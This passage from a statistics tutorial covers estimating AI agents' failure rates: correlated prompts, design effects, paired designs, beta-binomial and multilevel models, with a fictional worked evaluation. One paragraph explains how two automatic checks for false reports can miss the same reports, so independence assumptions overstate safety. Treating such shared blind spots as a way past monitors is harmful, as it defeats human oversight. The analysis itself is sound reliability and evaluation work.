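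### Narrow intervals from the wrong network

The simulation and the variance formula both assume that the network has the right arrows. If an arrow is missing, the interval can be narrow and in the wrong place. For example, a network with no arrow from tool error to failure implies that the share of failures involving a tool error is the same as the share of all runs involving one. Because t is fixed at 10%, the computed share is exactly 10%, with no uncertainty.

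Missing arrows are especially dangerous in chains of safeguards. Suppose that two automatic checks look for false reports, and that each missed 100 of 1,000 false reports in its own test. If an evaluator assumes that the checks fail independently, the probability that both miss a false report is about 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.3%. But the same reports may fool both checks. If the second check misses 60% of the false reports that get past the first, both will miss 6% of all false reports. Testing each check separately on another 100,000 reports would only narrow the interval around 1%. To detect the dependence, the evaluator must run both checks on the same reports and estimate the second check's miss rate on those that the first one missed. Jackson and colleagues warn that some simpler models of cybersecurity risk leave out such dependencies by treating their variables as independent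 or only weakly correlated.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present *CUBICS*, a framework for estimating how reliable a machine-learning component is in different situations. They tested a vision model on driving images and counted how many of the people in them it detected. Over all images, it found 16,101 of 24,650, or 65%. If the detections were independent and equally likely everywhere, the 95% interval would be about 64.7% to 65.9%. But in fog at dawn or dusk, the model found only 5 of 22 people, which gives an interval of 10% to 44% with a uniform prior. Someone who ignored the weather and the time of day would have a very precise estimate that was badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk.

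### Recent uses

CUBICS keeps a separate posterior for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and combines them according to how often each combination occurs. Engineers can set the starting estimates from design analyses and expert judgement, then update them with results from operation. In the driving test, both the detection rates and the frequencies of the situations came from the data set, so the overall figure describes the data set's mix of images, which may differ from the conditions on any particular road.

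Herd and colleagues report that combining the situations this way leaves about 21 times as much uncertainty in the overall detection rate as pooling all the images. Their measure of uncertainty is roughly 2 divided by the number of observations, so the factor of 21 means the combined estimate is about as uncertain as one from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. An ordinary simulation that drew the rates and frequencies from the same counts would give an overall interval about as narrow as the pooled one, so most of the extra width comes from the rules of subjective logic, the system CUBICS uses to combine estimates. The separate estimates are more useful for finding situations where detection is poor, or for calculating a new overall rate when the mix of situations changes.

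CUBICS can also update its estimates when the situation is uncertain. If the probability of clear weather was 80% and that of fog was 20%, it counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. This ignores that the failure is itself evidence about the weather. If the component fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, Bayes' theorem gives a 93% probability that the failure happened in fog. Splitting the failure 80 to 20 would make the estimated failure rates in clear weather and fog closer together than the true rates.

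*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* weights a model's success rate on each type of task by how often users request it. Benchmarks provide the counts of correct answers. The person assessing the model supplies the usage weights, as fixed numbers or as distributions, and a range of priors instead of a single one. A company whose staff mainly write Python and a law firm could therefore get different reliability estimates for the same model from the same benchmark results. The method can also estimate the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, if each task starts in a fresh session.

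Models of AI misuse depend much more on expert judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine Bayesian networks for different kinds of cyberattack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed and the damage if they do. The estimates for a world with little or no AI assistance came from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate how much AI changes these estimates, nine cybersecurity experts judged what a given benchmark score would mean for real attacks in one of the networks. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates at a larger scale, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

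A simulation then combined each expert's estimates and mixed the results across experts. In seven of the nine networks, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. The benchmark scores are data, but the link from a score to the success of a real attack is a judgement, so running the benchmark more times wouldn't reduce that part of the uncertainty. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the human ones and expressed less uncertainty, so using them would narrow the final intervals without any new evidence about attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them mainly so that experts can see which estimates they disagree about.

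## How repeated and related prompts reduce the information in the data

The intervals for the fictional evaluation have so far been calculated as if the 200 runs in each row were independent. But if the agent has failed on a prompt six times out of six, it will probably fail on it again, so a seventh run adds little information. Correlated runs contain less information about the agent's failure rate than the same number of independent ones. In the fictional data, accounting for this correlation reduces the evidence about tool errors from fairly strong to weak.

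### Where the correlation comes from

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same group, such as two runs of one prompt. It is 1 if runs in a group always have the same outcome, and 0 if their outcomes are no more alike than those of runs from different groups.

Different prompts can also form a group. Test writers often make many prompts from one template by changing the names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small mathematics model on school problems of this kind and estimated a ρ of 0.74 for problems from the same template. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about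 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ averages 0.90 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark gives only about as much information as 130 independent questions.

Prompts that share a document or a software environment are usually correlated too, though the strength varies a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether agents can resolve real software issues. But even a small ρ matters when groups are large. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

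A system prompt, the instructions that come before every task, affects all the runs at once. If its wording makes the agent careless, every failure rate in the table shifts, and adding more tasks doesn't average the shift away. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this point about anything that stays fixed throughout a test, including the agent's tools and the model that grades its answers. Measuring this uncertainty requires varying the component. When Messing tried four prompt wordings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, so wording made little difference there. An evaluator who has used only one system prompt can't tell whether the same is true of their own test.

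### The variance of a failure rate over several prompts

Suppose the evaluator draws M prompts at random from a large population and runs each one R times. Each prompt i has its own failure rate pᵢ. Across the population, these rates have mean μ and variance σ_b², where b stands for "between prompts". Suppose also that runs of the same prompt are independent once pᵢ is known. A single run of prompt i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let μ_w be the average of this variance over all prompts, where w stands for "within prompts".

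The observed failure rate of one randomly drawn prompt varies because the prompt may be easy or hard, and because its runs vary. These two variances add up to

σ_b² + μ_w/R

The estimated failure rate for a row is the average over M such prompts, so its variance is

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / M

More runs per prompt reduce only the μ_w part, while more prompts reduce both parts.

A single run of a random prompt has variance σ_b² + μ_w, which equals μ(1 − μ). Two runs of the same prompt have the same pᵢ, which gives them a covariance of σ_b². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation:

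ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

Using ρ, the variance of the estimated rate can also be written as

Var = μ(1 − μ)/(MR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

If all MR runs were independent, the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/(MR). The factor 1 + (R − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.5 and 10 runs per prompt, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

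The effective sample size for M prompts can't exceed M/ρ, however many times the evaluator runs each one. For 20 prompts with ρ = 0.5, the limit is 40. For a single prompt or item, it is 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured values of ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

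In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same variance formula by adding up covariances. Each task contributes R variances of σ_b² + μ_w and R(R − 1) covariances of σ_b², one for each ordered pair of different runs. Runs of different tasks have zero covariance. Dividing the total for all M tasks by (MR)² gives the formula. In their simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. The standard error of its success rate is 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent would give 2.5. In their framework, the same step also works at higher levels, such as business scenarios that each contain many tasks.

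### Failure on these prompts or on new ones

The observed 6% failure rate after a tool error can estimate two different quantities. The *fixed-benchmark rate* is the failure rate on the 20 prompts the evaluator tested. The *new-prompt rate* is the failure rate on the wider population of prompts from which those 20 came. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for success rates, which they call benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST.

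For the fixed-benchmark rate, the choice of prompts is not a source of error, because those prompts are the whole target. Its variance is therefore only

μ_w / (MR)

and enough runs can make it as small as the evaluator likes. For the new-prompt rate, σ_b²/M remains even after infinitely many runs.

The evaluator can estimate both components from each prompt's observed failure rate. The estimate of μ_w is the average, over all prompts, of the observed rate times one minus that rate, multiplied by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. The estimate of σ_b² is the sample variance of the observed rates minus μ_w/R, the part due to run-to-run noise.

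In the tool-error row, three prompts have observed rates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other 17 have rates of zero:

- μ_w = (10/9) × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.09) / 20 = 0.030
- σ_b² = 0.031 − 0.030/10 = 0.028
- ρ = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.030) = 0.48

Using these values, the evaluator can calculate the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate under different designs.

| Design | Total runs | For the fixed-benchmark rate | For the new-prompt rate |
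|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 10 runs each | 200 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 prompts, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 0.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 40 prompts, 5 runs each | 200 | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 prompts, 1 run each | 200 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |

Ten times as many runs of the same prompts would barely improve the estimate for new prompts, but spreading the original 200 runs over 200 prompts would cut the estimate's standard deviation by more than half.

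Most evaluators want to know how an agent will behave on tasks they haven't tested, so they need the new-prompt rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving theory test with published questions as an exception, since a learner needs to answer only those questions. The fixed-benchmark rate is also enough if a developer only wants to check whether an update has broken something on a standard set of tests.

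The new-prompt rate depends on a stronger assumption, that the prompts were drawn at random from a defined population, and evaluators rarely draw them that way. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different statistical model. If the evaluator wrote the 20 prompts to be unusually tricky, running them more times won't correct for that.

Some cases fall between the two targets because the tested prompts are a large share of a limited pool. Survey statisticians then multiply σ_b² by 1 − M/N, where N is the number of prompts in the pool. If only 40 suitable prompts existed and the evaluator had tested 20 of them, the standard deviation would be 2.9 points instead of 3.9. If the evaluator had tested all 40, the σ_b² term would be zero, leaving the formula for the fixed-benchmark rate. This correction can matter a lot for benchmarks that draw on few sources.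 When Qiu left it out, predictions of how much the score would vary were wrong by 13% to 35%.

Hariri and colleagues' Bayesian method estimates the fixed-benchmark rate by computing a posterior for each prompt, normally from a uniform prior, and averaging over the prompts. They prove that this ranks models in the same order as the observed averages, so the method works well for ranking. It is poorly suited to rare failures, because the uniform prior adds one imagined failure for every prompt. In the tool-error row, that would add 20 imagined failures to the 12 real ones, giving an estimated rate of 32/240, or 13.3%. An evaluator who wants a separate posterior for each prompt therefore needs a prior that puts most of its weight on low rates.

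### How much repeated runs help in practice

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Each model ran five times on each problem with each of two prompt wordings, for a total of 15,840 runs. The medians below are for the more detailed wording and cover 14 models, because the other two had inconsistent settings.

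The median ρ was 0.74. On average across the 16 models, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. With five runs per problem, a ρ of 0.74 gives a design effect of about 4, so an interval for new problems should be about twice as wide as one that treats the runs as independent. Zhou and colleagues checked this by resampling whole problems and then runs within them, and found the correct interval was 2.05 times as wide.

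For the fixed benchmark, the usual interval, which treats all runs as independent, was instead 1.96 times too wide, because it includes differences in difficulty that don't matter when the problems stay the same. GPT-4.1, for example, solved about 60% of the problems. Its usual interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the 99 tested. In simulations based on three of the models, the usual 95% interval contained the success rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

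Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition can divide the variance for new problems by at most

1 + μ_w/σ_b²

The median value was 1.34, so repetition could narrow the typical model's interval by at most 14%. In the fictional tool-error row, where ρ is lower, the factor is about 2.1, and repetition could narrow the interval by at most 31%.

More prompts would be better than more runs if both were free, but a good prompt can be expensive to write and check. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_g the cost of a run. A budget of B then pays for B/(c_p + R × c_g) prompts, so the variance is proportional to

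(σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g)

A larger R lowers the left-hand factor and raises the right-hand one. Their product is smallest at

R* = √[(μ_w × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g)]

This is Zhou and colleagues' rule for the number of repeats. On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. For the fictional agent, R* is close to the square root of the cost ratio. Two runs per prompt would be best if a prompt cost four times as much as a run, and ten would be best if it cost about 93 times as much.

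The exact number of runs per problem matters less than the formula may suggest. If problems cost a tenth of the amount that makes five runs best, using five anyway would widen the interval by only 9%. Zhou and colleagues argue that runs on their benchmark should be repeated mainly to learn how much of the variance lies between problems, which can't be estimated from a single run of each. Two or three runs on half of the problems gave estimates of ρ that were off by about 0.1 on average.

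These results come from one benchmark and a fairly low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A higher temperature would probably increase μ_w and make repetition more useful. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate run noise. Suppose failure rates on yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each rate becomes exactly 0 or 1. Run noise disappears, but σ_b² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The evaluator would also be testing the model at a different temperature from the one people will use.

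### What remains of the fictional result

A quick way to allow for correlation is to divide the numbers of failures and runs by the design effect before updating the prior. This leaves the observed rates unchanged but widens the posterior.

The estimate of ρ is 0.48 in the tool-error row and 0.33 in the other row, where it depends on a single prompt. Taking ρ = 0.5 for both rows gives a design effect of 5.5. The 12 failures in 200 runs with tool errors then count as 2.2 failures in 36 runs, and the 4 failures in the other row count as 0.7. With a uniform prior, the posteriors are Beta(3.2, 35.2) and Beta(1.7, 36.6). The difference between the two rates has a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a standard deviation of 5.5. Under a normal approximation, the probability that runs with tool errors fail more often falls from about 0.97 to about 0.75.

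The result depends moderately on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective runs per row | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Probability of a higher rate after tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 3.9 points | 4.3 points | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 3.8 points | 5.5 points | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 27 | 3.7 points | 6.6 points | 0.71 |

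An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by shuffling the prompts. Suppose tool errors make no difference, so that the four prompts with failures would have produced 7, 4, 4 and 1 failures in either row. If the evaluator assigned the 40 prompts to the two rows at random, 12 or more of the 16 failures would land in the tool-error row 24% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which in effect shuffles individual runs, gave a probability of 3.5% for the same outcome. It made the evidence look much stronger than it was because it treated the 16 failures from four prompts as 16 separate observations.

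Discounting the counts is only a rough method, mainly because ρ is hard to estimate from a few failures. Without the prompt that failed seven times, the estimate for the tool-error row would drop from 0.48 to 0.26. Zhou and colleagues could estimate ρ from two or three runs because their models passed some problems and failed many others, but in the fictional evaluation, 36 of the 40 prompts produced no failures.

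The prior also has more influence after discounting. Its two imagined runs are now added to 36 effective runs instead of 200, which raises the mean failure rate after a tool error from 6.4% to 8.3%. Switching to the Jeffreys prior would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.78. A Beta posterior for 2.2 failures in 36 runs also poorly describes an agent that almost never fails on most prompts and often fails on a few, so the fuller models of prompt variation describe the spread of rates directly.

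The shortcut can work well when ρ comes from better data. On the mathematics problems from ten templates, Qiu's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from separate problems, raised coverage to 93%. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from at least 15 sources, because predictions from smaller samples were much less reliable.

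Many researchers resample whole groups instead of estimating ρ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. This method also needs enough groups to be reliable. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two code repositories. In the fictional row without a tool error, all the failures come from one prompt, so the 36% of resamples that leave out that prompt would show no failures.

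Correlation also weakens results with no failures, and data without failures contain no information about ρ. In Kaur's calculation, no failures in 520 independent prompts gave an upper bound of 0.57%. If the prompts were instead ten variants each of 52 templates, and ρ were 0.74 as in Qiu's mathematics problems, they would be equivalent to only 68 independent prompts, and the upper bound would be 4.3%. The value of ρ could be quite different for a rare harmful output, but a developer who reports 0.57% assumes ρ is zero.

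### Using the same prompts in both conditions

Running every prompt both with and without a tool error can remove much of the noise that comes from differences between prompts.

Let the subscript 1 stand for runs with a tool error and 0 for runs without one. If the two conditions use separate prompts, M in each, the two estimated rates are independent and their variances add:

Var(difference) = (σ₁² + σ₀²)/M + (μ₁ + μ₀)/(MR)

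Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances between prompts, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average variances within them.

If both conditions use the same M prompts, the two estimates are no longer independent, a point that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. A prompt that is hard without a tool error is probably hard with one too. Let c be the correlation between the two failure rates across prompts. The variance becomes

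Var(difference) = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2cσ₁σ₀)/M + (μ₁ + μ₀)/(MR)

The bracket σ₁² + σ₀² − 2cσ₁σ₀ is the variance, across prompts, of the effect that a tool error has on a prompt's failure rate. If a tool error adds the same number of percentage points to every prompt's rate, the bracket is zero. Prompt difficulty then cancels, and enough runs can make the comparison as precise as the evaluator wants. For a given M, pairing does not change the variance if c is zero, and increases it if c is negative.

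In the fictional data, the variances between prompts are 0.028 and 0.007. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference for three designs with 400 runs in total. The evaluator can't estimate c from the existing data, because no prompt appears in both rows.

| Design | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts in each condition, all different, 10 runs each | 4.4 points | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
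| The same 20 prompts in both conditions, 10 runs each | 4.4 points | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |
| The same 40 prompts in both conditions, 5 runs each | 3.3 points | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |

The evaluator already had 40 prompts, so the design in the last row would have needed no extra prompts or runs. It would have been better even with no correlation, because each condition would have covered twice as many prompts.

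Pairing may help less with rare failures than with ordinary test scores. Most prompts here have a failure rate near zero in either condition, so a tool error can't raise the rate by the same amount on every prompt. If it raises the rate on only a few vulnerable prompts, the effect varies a lot between prompts, and only testing more prompts will reduce that part of the variance.

In tests of general ability, the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing works well. Wang calculates how large a difference between two models must be to reach the 5% significance level on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the difference must be 11 percentage points without pairing and with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

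Repeated runs can be very useful in a paired comparison, even though Zhou and colleagues found that they hardly improve the estimate of a single model's score. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, which leaves noise from repeated runs as the main source of error. In one of Wang's examples, which compares two training runs from the same starting point, the noise from repeated runs was about six times the noise from the choice of questions. Wang also found that, on one coding test, the choice of questions added more noise than repeated runs at a temperature of 0.2 but less at 0.8.

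Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons of two systems that also accounts for related prompts that share a passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the approach to any number of models.

The distinction between the two target rates also matters when estimating a change in success rate. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 507 business tasks. On the 98 retail tasks, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If the two versions had attempted different tasks, the 3.9-point rise would have had a standard error of 5.9 points. Milletarì and Kundu report 0.8 points. Run noise alone would produce a standard error of about that size with 20 runs per task, so the reported figure probably applies to the improvement on those 98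 tasks and is too small for the improvement on new ones.

Counting the tasks that improved or worsened gives better evidence about new tasks. The retail success rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37. If a rise and a fall were equally likely on a new task, and the tasks were independent, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 16 would occur less than once in 1,000 times. So the training very probably helps on more retail tasks than it harms, although this count doesn't measure how much the success rate changes.

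## Models that let failure rates vary between prompts

Dividing the counts by a design effect works only if the evaluator has a good estimate of ρ, and it still describes the agent with a single failure rate. Another model gives each prompt its own failure rate and estimates both the average rate and how much the rates vary between prompts. For the fictional agent, this model gives about the same answer as dividing by the design effect, a probability of roughly 0.8 that tool errors are associated with more failures. It also shows how much that answer depends on assumptions the evaluator can't test with 20 prompts.

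### The beta-binomial model

Let θ be the mean failure rate over all the prompts the evaluator cares about, for one row of the table. In the beta-binomial model, each prompt's own rate comes from the distribution

Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The parameter d describes how similar the prompts are. The rates have variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), and a single run of a random prompt has variance θ(1 − θ), so the intraclass correlation is

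ρ = 1 / (d + 1)

ρ is 0.5 when d = 1 and 0.04 when d = 24. With θ = 6% and d = 1, about 75% of prompts fail less than 1% of the time and about 4% fail more than half the time. This is much closer to the fictional data than the same 6% rate for every prompt.

The number of failures y in R runs of one prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(y) = C(R, y) × B(dθ + y, d(1 − θ) + R − y) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ))

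B is the beta function, which standard software can calculate. The formula averages the ordinary binomial probability over all the rates the prompt might have, so the evaluator can learn θ without first estimating 20 separate rates.

θ is the new-prompt rate. For the fixed-benchmark rate, the evaluator needs the rates of the tested prompts, and for given θ and d, each of these has the posterior Beta(dθ + y, d(1 − θ) + R − y). With θ = 6% and d = 1, the prompt that failed 7 times in 10 has an estimated rate of 64%, and a prompt with no failures has 0.5%. The average over the 20 prompts is 6.0%, whereas a uniform prior for each prompt gave 13.3%.

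Milletarì and Kundu don't assume a shape for the distribution of rates, because their variance formula needs only its mean and variance. The shape matters if the evaluator wants to know how many prompts fail more than half the time, or needs to compute an interval from a few prompts. The observed rates don't show this shape directly because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, tasks with identical true rates will still have different observed rates after a limited number of runs.

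### Fitting the model to the fictional data

Bowyer and colleagues fit this model by *importance sampling*, which draws parameters from the prior and weights them by how well they explain the data:

1. Draw θ from a uniform distribution and d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 1.
2. Calculate the beta-binomial probability of each prompt's count and multiply these probabilities. The product is the weight of the draw.
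3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Resample the values of θ with replacement, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values as the 95% credible interval.

In the tool-error row, three prompts failed 7, 4 and 1 times and the other seventeen never failed, so the weight is

w = P(7) × P(4) × P(1) × P(0)¹⁷

For a draw with θ = 5% and d = 1, the four probabilities are 0.0073, 0.012, 0.043 and 0.86, and the weight is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A draw with θ = 20% and the same d gets a weight about 80 times smaller. If every run independently had a 6% chance of failure, the best-fitting common rate, the same product would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The data are therefore about 60 million times as probable under the first draw as under independent runs.

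Most draws have a θ that is far too high and get almost no weight. In this example, 10,000 weighted draws give only about as much precision as 900 ordinary ones, so using more is sensible.

The table shows the results when each row has its own θ and d. The second beta-binomial line uses a Gamma(1, 0.1) prior, which has a mean of 10. Luettgau and colleagues use this prior for the corresponding parameter in one of their models.

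| Model | Rate after a tool error | Rate without a tool error | Probability of a higher rate after tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 6.4% (3.5% to 10.2%) | 2.5% (0.8% to 5.0%) | 0.98 |
| Beta-binomial, prior mean of d = 1 | 8.0% (2% to 19%) | 4.4% (0.5% to 14%) | 0.77 |
| Beta-binomial, prior mean of d = 10 | 6.7% (1.6% to 16%) | 3.0% (0.3% to 10%) | 0.83 |

Under the first beta-binomial prior, the difference between the rates has a mean of 3.6 points and a standard deviation of 5.6. Discounting the counts with ρ = 0.5 gives almost the same values, 3.8 and 5.5 points. The 95% interval for ρ in the tool-error row is about 0.28 to 0.84. Three prompts with failures are little evidence of how much failure rates vary across 20 prompts, so the prior has a lot of influence.

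That influence is even larger when no run fails. If 20 prompts were each run 10 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5% assuming independent runs, 8.4% under the first beta-binomial prior and 4.8% under the second. Data without any failures give no way to choose between these bounds.

### How the model performed in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the model on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions, grouped as in a reading test where several questions share a passage. They drew θ and d from the model's priors. Only the Bayesian model with groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage was too low for intervals that ignored the groups and for intervals from the central limit theorem with a correction for groups.

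The matching priors helped, as in the simpler experiments, so the researchers repeated the test with true success rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. Coverage stayed close to ideal in the first three cases and followed much the same pattern in the others. But these tests varied only θ and still drew d from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which implies a less than 2% probability that ρ is below 0.2. That prior would be a poor choice for tasks from the same code repository, where Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04. The Gamma(1, 0.1) prior implies about a 9% probability that ρ is 0.04 or lower.

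### Clustered standard errors and bootstraps

Two popular methods allow for groups without a prior or an assumed shape. A *clustered standard error* starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of runs in the same group:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

N is the total number of runs, ȳ is the overall failure rate, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs that share a group. If runs of the same prompt tend to fail together, most of the sum comes from products of two positive deviations, so the standard error grows. In the tool-error row, it rises from 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

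A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole prompts. The evaluator draws 20 prompts with replacement from the original 20, keeps all ten runs of each, calculates the failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates.

| Method | Interval after a tool error | Interval without a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | −1.5% to 13.5% | −1.8% to 5.8% |
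| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 14.5% | 0% to 6% |
| Beta-binomial, prior mean of d = 1 | 2% to 19% | 0.5% to 14% |

The first two methods give impossible lower limits, since a failure rate can't be negative and an agent that has failed can't have a rate of zero. Their upper limits are probably too low. Twenty prompts could easily miss the few on which the agent often fails, and resampling them can't add a prompt with a higher failure rate than those already seen. If the agent doesn't fail on any prompt, both methods give an interval of zero width.

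Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both work well with more prompts and more frequent failures. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals for the success rate on new problems had coverage of 92.7% to 94.9% with clustered standard errors and 93.5% to 94.8% with the cluster bootstrap. Coverage was 94.9% to 95.6% with a two-level bootstrap, which resamples problems and then runs within each problem. This version counts some of the run noise twice, but that widened the intervals by less than 5%.

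An evaluator with a hundred unrelated prompts and a failure rate of 30% therefore gains little from a Bayesian model. With 20 prompts and a few failures, the beta-binomial intervals are more sensible, as long as the evaluator also reports them under another prior for d.

### A logistic model with prompt effects

The beta-binomial model treats each row separately, so it can't use the fact that the same prompt appears with and without a tool error. A *multilevel logistic model* can. For prompt i, let x be 1 with a tool error and 0 without one:

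log odds of failure = α + βx + uᵢ + vᵢx

- α is the log odds for a typical prompt without a tool error.
- β is the effect of a tool error on a typical prompt.
- uᵢ is how much more failure-prone prompt i is than a typical prompt. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σᵤ.
- vᵢ is how much more, or less, a tool error affects prompt i than a typical prompt. It has mean 0 and standard deviation σᵥ.

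Software estimates all of these together, usually by simulation. The fictional data can't separate vᵢ from uᵢ, because no prompt appears in both rows.

Leaving out vᵢ can make a comparison look too precise. The documentation for a package from Tidyverse, a family of tools for the programming language R, gives a worked example. Three language models answered 25 R questions three times each, and another model graded the answers. A test for any difference between the models gave a p-value of 0.86 with only the first run of each question, and 0.27 with all three runs and an effect for each question.

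That analysis has one effect per question, shared by all three models, and no effect for a particular model on a particular question. If one model has a blind spot and gets a question wrong three times, the analysis treats this as three separate signs that the model is worse overall. With enough repeats, a few blind spots would look like a significant difference, even if the models were equally good on new questions. An effect for each combination of model and question, which corresponds to vᵢ, would prevent this.

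### Getting back to the table

The coefficient β isn't the change in the average failure rate, and it can be a very misleading substitute for it. Suppose α = −7.2, β = 1.8 and σᵤ = 3, and a tool error has the same effect on every prompt's log odds:

| | Without a tool error | With a tool error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt (uᵢ = 0) | 0.07% | 0.45% | 6.0 |
| Average over all prompts | 2.0% | 6.1% | 3.2 |

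A tool error multiplies the odds of failure by 6 on every prompt, but the odds calculated from the average failure rate rise only by a factor of about 3. This is the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio again, with many levels of difficulty instead of two. The averages depend mostly on a few prompts with a high uᵢ, where the agent already fails often and the rate has less room to rise. In percentage points, the average rate rises more than the typical prompt's rate, by 4 points compared with 0.4.

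To get the entries of the table, the evaluator has to average over prompts:

1. Take one posterior draw of α, β, σᵤ and σᵥ.
2. Draw the effects u and v for a few thousand imaginary new prompts.
3. Calculate each prompt's probability of failure with x = 0 and with x = 1, and average each over the prompts. This gives one draw of p₀ and one of p₁.
4. Repeat this for every posterior draw. The differences between p₁ and p₀ form the posterior for the risk difference.

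These steps give the new-prompt rates. To get the fixed-benchmark rates, the evaluator replaces the imaginary prompts in the second step with the posterior draws of uᵢ and vᵢ for the tested prompts.

### Paired comparisons with one run per prompt

If each prompt has only one run in each condition, a simpler model is enough. Bowyer and colleagues designed one for two language models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two conditions. Each question gets a pair of normally distributed scores, one for each language model, and a language model answers correctly if its score is above zero. The correlation between the scores represents shared difficulty, and its prior has a mean of 1/3.

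The data reduce to four counts: the questions both models got right, those only the first got right, those only the second got right, and those neither got right. The statistical model gives a probability for each of the four outcomes, and importance sampling works as before.

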